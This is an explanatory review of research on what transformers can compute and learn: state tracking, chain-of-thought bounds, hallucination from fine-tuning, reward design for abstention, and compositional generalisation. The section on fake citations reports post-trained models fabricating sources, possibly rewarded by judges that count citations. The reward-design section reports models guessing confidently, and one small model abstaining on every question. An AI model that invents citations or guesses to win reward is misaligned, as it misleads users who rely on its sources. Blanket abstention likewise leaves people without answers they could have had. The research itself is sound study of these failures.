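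Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the father of each mother, and asks for one person's maternal grandfather. The tokens in the second list have to pass on their information before the layer has identified the right mother. To be sure of including her father, they would have to pass on nearly the whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits. But the layer can pass on only about H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens), d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each number. If the list needs more bits than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

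For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the capacity is about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people. A second layer would also remove this limit, because the first could find the mother and the second could look up her father. Peng and colleagues' results for deeper networks depend on unproved conjectures about complexity, much as the argument about five objects does.

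So the theorem explains little about why a model with dozens of layers can't name the capital of Hamlet's country. That question has only one bridge, Denmark, and the facts come from the model's weights rather than from a long list in the prompt.

### Why these proofs say little about short problems

The result about five objects applies to sequences of unlimited length. For any fixed maximum length, the number of possible puzzles is finite, and a large enough network could in principle store the answer to each. That network would be enormous, but a far smaller one could combine updates in rounds. By the formula log₂(n + 1), 32 layers could be enough for a chain of more than four billion updates.

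The formula gives only a minimum, and a real network may need several layers for each round. But even at four layers per round, a 32-layer model could complete eight rounds, enough for about 250 updates. If a model of that size loses track of an apple after three moves, the circuit argument doesn't explain the error. Weights that can track the apple very probably exist, but either training hasn't found them or the model doesn't apply what it learned to that wording.

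### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out the arrangement after every swap only has to compute one easy update at a time. It runs through its layers again for each token it writes, so its sequential computation grows with the length of the text, and the TC⁰ limit no longer applies.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows how the benefit of written steps depends on their number. If the number can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is slight at best. The 2023 paper placed such models within L, the class of problems that need very little memory. A later result, which *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises, places them within TC⁰.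 So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a logarithmic number of steps can't overcome the limit on tracking five objects.

It is harder to prove how many steps a given task needs. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, did this for a simplified transformer in which each head attends to a single earlier position. In this model, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for three tasks:

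- deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones (the *parity* problem)
- multiplying two numbers
- finding the median of a list

In a network of one-way links with no loops, finding out whether one point leads to another takes even more steps, at least on the order of E log V for E links and V points. These bounds are close to the best possible, since known methods need at most a logarithmic factor more.

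Parity and multiplication are in TC⁰, so the circuit argument doesn't imply that a transformer needs written steps for them. The two theories give different results because they simplify attention differently. One assumes that a head attends to a single position, which prevents it from counting, while the other lets a head average over many positions, as real attention does. But Amiri and colleagues point to evidence that real transformers also seem to need written steps for parity and multiplication, so the cruder single-position model may better predict what trained networks do on these tasks.

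*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on how accurate any transformer can be without using the content of its written reasoning, no matter how developers train it. The model can't exceed these limits by writing more text unless later tokens depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs need longer chains of these dependent tokens. The text needn't be readable or accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

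The paper also tests this on word problems. Small transformers trained from scratch were perfectly accurate at every input length with their written reasoning, and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Open-weight reasoning models given the same problems in words also fell to their baseline without written reasoning. When its length was limited, written reasoning helped these models less as the problems grew, as the theory predicts.

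### Four levels of difficulty

Much everyday tracking is simpler than the extreme case of tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps. The StateBench paper sorts tracking problems into four levels, which correspond to ways of assigning a value to a variable in a computer program. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | Code example | What decides the present value |
|---|---|---|
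| Immutable | `let x = 4` | The only assignment to x |
| By value | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest assignment to x |
| Self-referential | `x = x + 5` | The starting value and every change since |
| By reference | `x = y`, or the swap `(x, y) = (y, x)` | The history of other variables as well |

The paper's mathematical names for the levels are *r-trivial*, *aperiodic*, *soluble* and *general finite*. They come from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that every finite monoid breaks down into simple parts, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. For the first three levels, the parts are a switch that can be set only once, a "flip-flop" that holds the latest value, and a counter that returns to zero after a prime number of steps. The last level adds groups of rearrangements that don't break down further. Stacking blocks of layers, one for each part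 of a puzzle, produces a network that solves the whole puzzle.

A transformer can handle a switch with one attention head that checks whether an assignment has occurred. For a flip-flop, a head has to pick out the most recent assignment, and in the paper's construction this takes more precise numbers as the text grows. A counter is more elaborate but still needs no step-by-step work. Suppose a counter returns to zero at 5 and receives thirty increments of 2 and seven of 3. The total is 81, so the counter stands at 1, whatever the order of the increments. The paper's eight-layer construction counts the increments of each size separately and then works out the remainder. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the last level.

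Recurrent networks avoid the problem of fixed depth because they read tokens in order and carry a memory forward. The paper concentrates on *Gated DeltaNet*, whose memory is a matrix S. For each token it computes:

S_new = α(I − βkkᵀ)S_old + βkvᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector that sets where to write, v is what to write, β is the strength of the update, and α controls forgetting. With α = 1 and β = 1, the network erases what it had stored at k and writes v in its place, which is exactly an assignment by value. With β = 2, v = 0 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the update swaps the first two rows of the memory, which amounts to swapping two cups.

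The swap is possible because I − βkkᵀ multiplies anything stored along k by 1 − β, an eigenvalue that is negative when β is greater than 1. Some versions of Gated DeltaNet restrict β to at most 1, which rules out negative eigenvalues. The next table shows which levels each design can represent for sequences of any length. In it, "hard attention" means an idealised head that attends equally to all the positions that match best.

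| Design | Immutable | By value | Self-referential | By reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, fixed precision | Yes | At most partly | No | No |
| Ordinary attention, extra precision inside attention | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Averaging hard attention, precision grows with length | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Yes | Yes | At least partly | Not known |
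| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one entry depends on the unproved conjecture. The limits in the first two rows hold without it, but they apply to networks whose numerical precision doesn't increase enough as the text gets longer.

The fourth row shows how much such results can depend on arithmetic precision. Earlier work proved that a recurrent network without negative eigenvalues can't tell odd from even, but the proof assumed exact arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, such a network rounds to two decimal places, and its memory can alternate forever between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which lets it keep track of parity.

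### What small models learned from the puzzles themselves

StateBench derives its other three levels from by-reference puzzles by replacing each assignment by reference with an increment that produces the same value, with the value itself, or with the variable's initial value. All four versions of a puzzle therefore have the same variables and the same number of assignments, with the changes in the same places. The model chooses among five possible final states, so guessing scores 20%.

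They then trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on puzzles with 8 to 256 assignments, and tested them on puzzles with up to 64,000. They compared transformers, Gated DeltaNets and hybrids with both kinds of layer. The transformers learned immutable and by-value puzzles well at the training lengths. Those without position encoding, which marks each token's position in the text, got worse as soon as the puzzles became longer. Those with rotary encoding, a common method, did not get worse until the puzzles were about ten times the training length. Neither kind of transformer fully learned by-reference puzzles, even at the training lengths.

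The Gated DeltaNets were perfect on the first three levels up to 64,000 assignments. On by-reference puzzles, they were perfect at the training lengths. The version with β up to 1 failed as soon as the puzzles got longer, while the version with β up to 2 lasted to about ten times the training length. The hybrids behaved much like the Gated DeltaNets they contained.

Together with the theory, these results separate limits of training from limits of architecture. Even the most restricted transformer in the table can represent a solution to every immutable puzzle, at any length, so the architecture doesn't explain why trained transformers failed on longer ones. Training found weights that work only up to some length, although weights that work at every length exist. The same is true of the Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 on by-reference puzzles. But if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no weights let a transformer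 track by-reference updates of every length without writing anything down, so that limit comes from the architecture.

Two of the transformers' failures are harder to attribute to either training or architecture. On self-referential puzzles they also failed beyond the training lengths, but the proof that a solution exists uses hard attention, and nobody knows whether ordinary attention can represent every puzzle at that level. They also had trouble with by-reference puzzles of up to 256 assignments. Eight rounds of combining would be enough for 256 updates, so the theorem about unlimited length doesn't apply. The networks may have been too shallow for those rounds, or training may have missed an available solution.

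A limit that comes from training may still be hard to remove, because a proof that suitable weights exist gives no method for finding them. One theory, based on a simple programming language called C-RASP, predicts which problems transformers learn to solve on inputs longer than those in training. It covers only some by-value problems, and it helps explain failures at the by-value level but not at the immutable level.

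Part of the difficulty seems to come from *sensitivity*, or how much changes to an input affect the output. If a program sets x to 4 and later sets it to 2, changing the 4 makes no difference to the final value. If it keeps adding to x, changing any increment alters the result. For each puzzle, the StateBench researchers measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the answer. The median was 0.08 for immutable and by-value puzzles, 0.76 for self-referential ones and 0.75 for by-reference ones.

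The directly trained models also did worse on the more sensitive by-reference puzzles. This fits Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's 2024 argument that transformers have trouble learning sensitive functions. But the Gated DeltaNets were perfect on self-referential puzzles, which are just as sensitive, so high sensitivity alone doesn't make a puzzle too hard to learn.

Presenting the least sensitive by-reference puzzles first during training gave transformers with rotary encoding a small improvement at the training lengths and made almost no difference to the other models. This was only one attempt to help the models, and a different order or different data might work better.

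Sensitive tracking also occurs outside artificial puzzles. Many of the short Python functions in CruxEval, a test of whether models understand code, have very high sensitivity, and many others have very low sensitivity. This suggests that the harder levels matter for reading real programs, although the researchers did not check whether models make more mistakes on the sensitive ones.

### Pretrained and commercial models

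General training on text and code prepares models less well for these puzzles. The researchers tested OLMo 3 7B (a transformer), a 7-billion-parameter hybrid version of it, and several smaller models trained on the same collection of text. They wrote each puzzle in six ways, such as with people moving between rooms or someone filling in spreadsheet cells. They reported each model's best score on any of the six, which is generous.

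Nearly all the models did well on immutable puzzles. On by-value puzzles, the 7B models reached only about 90%, and all of them got worse with length, even within the lengths they had seen in pretraining. On by-reference puzzles, every model performed at chance at every length, even with as few as eight assignments.

The theorems can't explain that last result, because eight updates take only three rounds of combining. The hybrids allow a more direct comparison. A 275-million-parameter hybrid trained only on the puzzles learned the by-reference level at its training lengths, while a pretrained hybrid of the same size and type scored at chance. The two differ mainly in training, so the pretrained model's failure seems to come from training. The comparison doesn't show that changing ordinary pretraining could fix the failure without weakening the model's other abilities, since a model trained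 only on puzzles can devote all its capacity to them.

Wording also made a large difference. Small models were almost perfect on immutable puzzles presented as "magic numbers" hidden in an unrelated essay, but near chance on the same puzzles written as spreadsheet instructions. The underlying updates were identical, so theories about circuits don't explain this gap. A test that uses only one format can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how well a model tracks states.

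The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to produce the final state without a list of options. All four did well on the first two levels. On self-referential and by-reference puzzles, they got worse as the input grew longer and fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or roughly several hundred to a few thousand assignments, judging from the benchmark's token counts.

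It's hard to tell what caused this drop, because the StateBench paper doesn't report how much written reasoning the models it calls reasoning models could use, or whether they had tools. A model that could run code could solve every puzzle with a short program. A model with enough room to write down each update isn't subject to the TC⁰ limit, but it would need many steps and would have to get nearly all of them right. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors were never repaired, a model would get through 1,000 updates without a mistake about 37% of the time, and through 4,000 less than 2% of the time. A model that stopped writing after a few hundred steps would fail from too little computation instead, but the published scores would look much the same.

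## Training experiments on invented facts

An assistant that gives a wrong birthday may never have learned the date. It may have learned the date but produced a stronger association instead, or its training may have rewarded it for naming a date whether or not it knew one. The answer looks the same in each case, but researchers can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time: how often a fact appears in training, whether they ask for it directly, or the reward the model gets for saying "I don't know".

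### Varying how often a fact appears

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's prediction that false statements increase with the share of one-off facts. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and a typical error would be giving a real film the wrong director. As the one-off share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose almost in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below the one-off share because calibration also got worse, and miscalibration lowers the theorem's bound.

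They then *fine-tuned* four small transformers, meaning they trained existing models further, on 10,000 invented biographies. The share of one-off facts ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer one-off facts, the models again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster.

To vary calibration separately, Miao and Kearns held the one-off share at about 28% and, late in training, repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. This made the T5-Small model overconfident about the repeated biographies, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. That rate covers only what the model writes unprompted, and a model that has seen some biographies many times will generate those more often, so the repetition changed which facts the model tended to generate. When the researchers asked for a particular person's details, the error rate hardly changed, while in a model trained without the repetition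 it kept slowly improving.

The results also depended on the architecture. Repetition late in training made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, but repetition at the start reduced their hallucination rate by 8–10%.

The main result has a confounder. With a fixed number of examples, a training set with few one-off facts usually has fewer distinct facts too, so the model has less to learn and less to mix up. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, controlled for this in one experiment, but they measured correct new answers rather than false ones.

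Their study covers a case that Kalai and Vempala's theorem excludes, in which some unseen claims are more likely than others. They trained gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties, and varied the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. If each plausible candidate has probability p of being right, a model that draws from those candidates should produce p/(1 − p) correct new answers for every false one. With gpt-oss-20b, correct and false new answers both became more common as the share of these examples rose, provided the test materials came from the same version of the database.

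For materials added to the database later, nearly all the model's answers were new to it, whatever share of its training examples appeared only once. A higher share turned some wrong answers into right ones, raising the proportion of these materials that the model identified within 16 tries from 21.3% to 27.8%. Removing rare examples from training data could therefore reduce a model's correct guesses as well as its false ones, at least where the facts follow some pattern.

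### New facts that damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied facts that a model already has. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized question sets with different proportions of unknown facts. As a control, they also trained it on each set with the unknown facts removed.

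The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Including the unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but it did a lot of harm after 50. By then, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that PaLM 2-S had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point. A model trained on facts that PaLM 2-S got right some of the time still answered 97.5% of the same questions correctly.

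A simple formula fits test accuracy across all the runs fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) both reproduce the effect. In the second, more detailed study, Kaplan's team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the team left the unknown facts out of the training, accuracy finished at about 96%. Models with 7 and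 8 billion weights showed the same pattern.

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million random identifiers lowered it by 4 at most. The experiment tested the popular explanation that training on answers a model doesn't know teaches it to guess, and another explanation that the network runs out of capacity. The result counts against both, because under either one the kind of name shouldn't matter much.

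They conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In their account, a matrix W acts as the model's memory and turns a vector k for each place into scores for the possible countries. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes W, which raises the score for "Milan is in Greece" in proportion to the dot product k(Bergadena) · k(Milan). That product is large when the model represents the two names similarly, and small when a random identifier replaces Bergadena. An experiment with four degrees of similarity fits this account well. Learning 10,000 new facts caused drops of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

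Most of the damage is avoidable. Kaplan's team added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The drop in performance on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. This kind of hallucination therefore comes from how the model is trained, since changing the objective largely removes it without changing the architecture.

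The experiment with random names doesn't rule out guessing as a cause of other errors, because it counts mistakes on questions the model used to get right, and guessing is mainly a concern for questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating whatever responses the fine-tuning data gave to such questions. Confident errors may start even earlier. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn facts about others.

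### Known facts that the model fails to use

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to pretraining text that usually associates short distances with walking. In its theory, a prompt activates a correct association and a shortcut, and the odds of a wrong answer depend on how much more common the shortcut was in pretraining. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

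Their experiments are more informative. They wrote 2,925 descriptions of scientists. Each fit two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled one of them out. The models chose between the two names and separately answered two direct questions about the deciding fact. With little written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both direct questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain all of these errors. More reasoning cut its error rate to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude's error rate was 0.2% even with little reasoning.

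These results support the idea that something overrides facts the model has learned, but they don't show that pretraining frequency is responsible. Hu and colleagues tested released models and couldn't count how often each association appeared in the training data. They used scientists' Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of fame, and found that GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (8.2% of questions) than in other cases (13.5%). They suggest that narrower associations matter instead, such as those between a scientist and a particular award. Testing that would require training models on the same facts while varying the frequency of those associations.

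### Why post-trained models invent citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi asked whether post-training encourages fabrication by favoring answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi compared the pretrained versions of three open models with versions from three later stages of each model's post-training. Naboulsi registered four predictions and fixed the set of 900 questions before testing began. A third of the questions concerned well-known court cases or papers, a third real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation.

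Comparing obscure with unanswerable questions was meant to separate inability from incentive as causes of fabrication. A model can rarely recall an obscure paper and can never correctly cite one that doesn't exist, so if inability were the only cause, the model should behave similarly on both. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure papers.

This prediction failed. On obscure works, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, but the rise was about as steep for well-known works. The first analysis had too few models to be conclusive. With three more models, the rise was if anything slightly less steep for obscure works than for well-known ones. Fabrication rose more slowly on unanswerable questions, possibly because it was already more common there before post-training.

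The result is evidence against an incentive to fabricate specifically when the real source is hard to recall. There could still be a general incentive to cite something, which would raise fabrication everywhere. But most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers, so rewards in the later stages can't be the main cause.

The results clearly supported the second prediction, that asking for citations would raise fabrication more in post-trained models. Asking for at least two citations raised their fabrication rate from 34% to 74% of answers, while asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. In the three pretrained models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to 1%, largely because the models mostly stopped citing anything. Not all pretrained models show this drop, however. In a fourth,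 Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 48% to 72%.

Each model's weights were the same under every prompt, so a lack of knowledge can't by itself explain why the request made such a difference. But the models may simply have been following an instruction that they couldn't follow truthfully. Part of the increase also arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one.

The third prediction concerned activations. Naboulsi trained a probe to tell true general statements from false ones, but it did no better than chance on citations. A probe trained on citations themselves worked much better. Given one real and one fabricated citation from new questions, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 52% for a measure of question difficulty. The activations therefore contain information related to fabrication, though this doesn't show that the model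 uses it. The test used a compressed copy of an 8-billion-weight model because the planned 70-billion-weight test was too expensive.

The fourth prediction was that a simple judge, based on the number and style of citations but not their accuracy, would prefer post-trained answers. It did 86% of the time, but the preference almost disappeared when two answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counts sources without checking them could therefore favor fabrication, but Naboulsi didn't change any model's reward, so the study can't show that this happened in training.

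The exact rates are also uncertain. An AI judge decided which citations were fabricated, and one person's labels agreed with 78% of the citations it called fabricated. The large differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other researchers have changed the reward directly. They mostly use a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The models in *KARL* (2026), when given a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, became more accurate but soon stopped abstaining altogether.

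*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group of responses to one question contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average score is −0.75. Each abstention is then 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it, so training makes abstention more likely on that question. The threshold for answering is again 50%.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a bonus for abstaining cut Qwen 3 4B's wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41% of questions, which left about 49% correct. At most 67.5% were correct before, so correct answers fell by at most 19 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by 22. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but a poor one if wrong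 answers do no harm.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a smaller drop for Qwen3-8B, whose overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level. On the questions it still attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one factual test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on a harder science test. The model had mostly learned to abstain on questions it would have answered wrongly.

These experiments are the most direct tests of whether rewards cause guessing, because the model starts with the same knowledge and only the reward changes. They support Kalai and colleagues' claim that rewards affect how often a model guesses. They don't test whether public leaderboards lead developers to choose rewards that encourage guessing.

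Penalizing errors can also fail badly. With the same bonus that worked for Qwen, the smaller Granite 3.3 2B abstained on every question. In *KARL*, abstention rose sharply and accuracy fell under a fixed three-way reward. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing more from that question. The opposite problem arose on open-ended questions in the medical study, where the model initially said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

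*TIAR* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed threshold by setting the reward for abstaining at 1 − 2p, where p is the model's estimated success rate on the question. The reward is then almost 1 for questions the model always gets wrong and almost −1 for questions it always gets right.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes the collapse mathematically and favors a different remedy, close to a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and training rewards both correctness and accurate confidence. Training measures the accuracy of the confidence with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. Correctness must count for more than confidence, or a model could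 do well by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

### Which results should hold for larger models

The link between facts that appear only once in the training data and false statements is the finding most likely to hold for models of any size, because a theorem predicts it and the experiments found an effect in the same direction. But Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied too much between models to give a reliable formula, and their repetition method had opposite effects in two kinds of small transformer.

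Gekhman's team found damage from fine-tuning in PaLM 2-S, the middle size of a commercial family, so the problem isn't limited to tiny models. The matrix account predicts less damage when representations have more dimensions and the model is more confident of its old facts, so the largest models may lose less. The citation results cover only open models, with 8 to 72 billion weights.

Abstention training seems the most sensitive to the starting model, because the same reward produced a useful balance between answering and abstaining in a 4-billion-weight model but made a 2-billion-weight model abstain on every question. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, which shows that a commercial model can learn to abstain often without always abstaining, but we can't tell from this result which training method was used.

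## Training experiments on combining facts and steps

Better training data often helps models combine facts they already know individually. This may be because the model has learned a general way of combining facts, or because the new data contained more of the combinations in the test.

### An older dispute about new words

A person who learns a new verb, say "dax", can understand "dax twice" straight away. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability, which they called systematicity.

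Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks can combine familiar words in new ways. They used recurrent networks rather than transformers, and trained them on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and jumping, four times. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then removed every longer command containing "jump" from the training data, leaving "jump" by itself and all the commands with "walk", "run" and "look". The best network translated only 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands correctly.

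Accuracy on the same test with "turn left" was 90.3%. A left turn is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the training data still showed how that action fits into longer sequences. Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on "jump" to 38.3% with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A network that had learned what "twice" means in general wouldn't need so many examples. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation, so even a high score might not have been evidence of it.

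Different training later solved the problem with new words. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one puzzle "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "repeat three times", but both words meant something else in another puzzle. The network therefore had to infer meanings from a few examples in the prompt instead of memorising them. Given a new grammar, the best run answered every question correctly, while people got 80.7% right.

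For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words during training. The error rate on "jump" fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same transformer after ordinary training, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. But the error rate was still 100% on commands that required longer action sequences than any in the training data. They conclude that the method works only when a new puzzle resembles the practice puzzles.

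### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on problems in which every step is known. They represented each problem as a *computation graph*, where the points are intermediate results and the arrows show which results depend on which. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, we multiply 9 by 7 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then we multiply 4 by 7 to get 28 and add the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. The graph gets wider and deeper as the numbers get longer.

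GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Including all the written steps in the training examples didn't fix this, and neither did training for much longer, which cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them.

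Dziri and colleagues took each intermediate result in a test problem, along with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often the same piece of graph occurred in the training data. These pieces were much more common in problems that the model got right. They conclude that the model mostly matches familiar pieces instead of applying a general procedure. The counts show only a correlation, but the model's written steps support the same conclusion. In 82.3% of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, the model made at least one mistake in its steps. If it had calculated the answer from those steps, the mistakes would usually have made the answer wrong.

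The paper also argues that errors build up. Let ε be the chance that a correct result leads to a wrong one at the next step, and let c be the highest chance that a wrong result leads back to a correct one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies:

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

If c is zero, errors compound as they do over a long run of tracking updates, and the limit falls towards zero. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the limit levels off at 90%. Dziri and colleagues assume c is tiny, which is reasonable for a model that writes each step once and never revisits it. A reasoning model that checks its work may have a much higher c. The argument also applies to a person working through the steps on paper, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to transformers.

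### Training that makes multiplication learnable

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly without writing down any steps. Its training began with examples that included the steps, and the researchers removed a few more steps in each pass through the data until only questions and answers were left. The same kind of network trained on questions and answers from the start got less than 1% right, and so did one with 12 layers. A larger model may still do better if it is pretrained, since the paper cites a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95%.

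Ordinary training soon produced a network that predicted the outer digits of the answer, but its predictions of the middle digits never improved. The middle digits depend on more products. In 12 × 34, the last digit depends only on 2 × 4. The digit before it depends on 2 × 3 and 1 × 4, which add up to 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 is carried. When both numbers have four digits, a middle digit can depend on four products as well as everything carried from the right.

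In the successful network, the first layer stores products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues then trained a network without any written steps, but with an extra objective of predicting the running total behind each digit, and it also became perfectly accurate. Failure at this size was therefore a limit of training. The training and test problems were the same size, so the experiment doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed on problems larger than those in its training data.

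*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing numbers in a single row. If the products of the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. Because that network is designed around the grid, its success is weak evidence of what a standard transformer can learn from ordinary text.

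### Combining two facts from memory

To name the capital of Hamlet's country, a model must combine facts stored in its weights, whereas a multiplication problem contains all the information needed to solve it. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied questions like the one about Hamlet using invented facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts, 20 about each of 2,000 entities. The training data also included many two-hop conclusions, which combine two facts. None of these conclusions used a randomly chosen 5% of the facts, so the network learned those facts only individually.

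After 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly but got at most 9.2% of new combinations right, even when both facts had appeared in other combinations. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations of those facts became nearly perfect. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. On combinations of the held-out facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

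To see why, Wang and colleagues replaced activations at particular points in the network with activations from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers use the first fact to find the bridge, and the upper layers use the bridge to look up the second fact. If the question is when Barack's wife was born, the lower layers produce "Michelle" and the upper layers produce "1964". The upper layers therefore need their own copy of Michelle's birth year, and training puts one there only if that fact was the second step in some training example. The held-out facts were never used that way, so for questions about them, the lower layers still found the right bridge but the upper layers had no fact to retrieve.

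The researchers think grokking happens because combining facts takes less storage than memorising conclusions. With nine conclusions for every fact, a network that memorised everything would store about 380,000 items, while one that combined facts would store two copies of each fact, at most 80,000 items. A standard penalty on large weights favours the more compact solution, and increasing this penalty made grokking happen sooner. Raising the ratio of conclusions to single facts also made it happen sooner, but adding more data at the same ratio made no difference.

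Comparing two people's ages doesn't require a second copy of each fact, because the network's lower layers can look up both ages at once. On this task, the network generalised even to facts that had never been part of a comparison in training.

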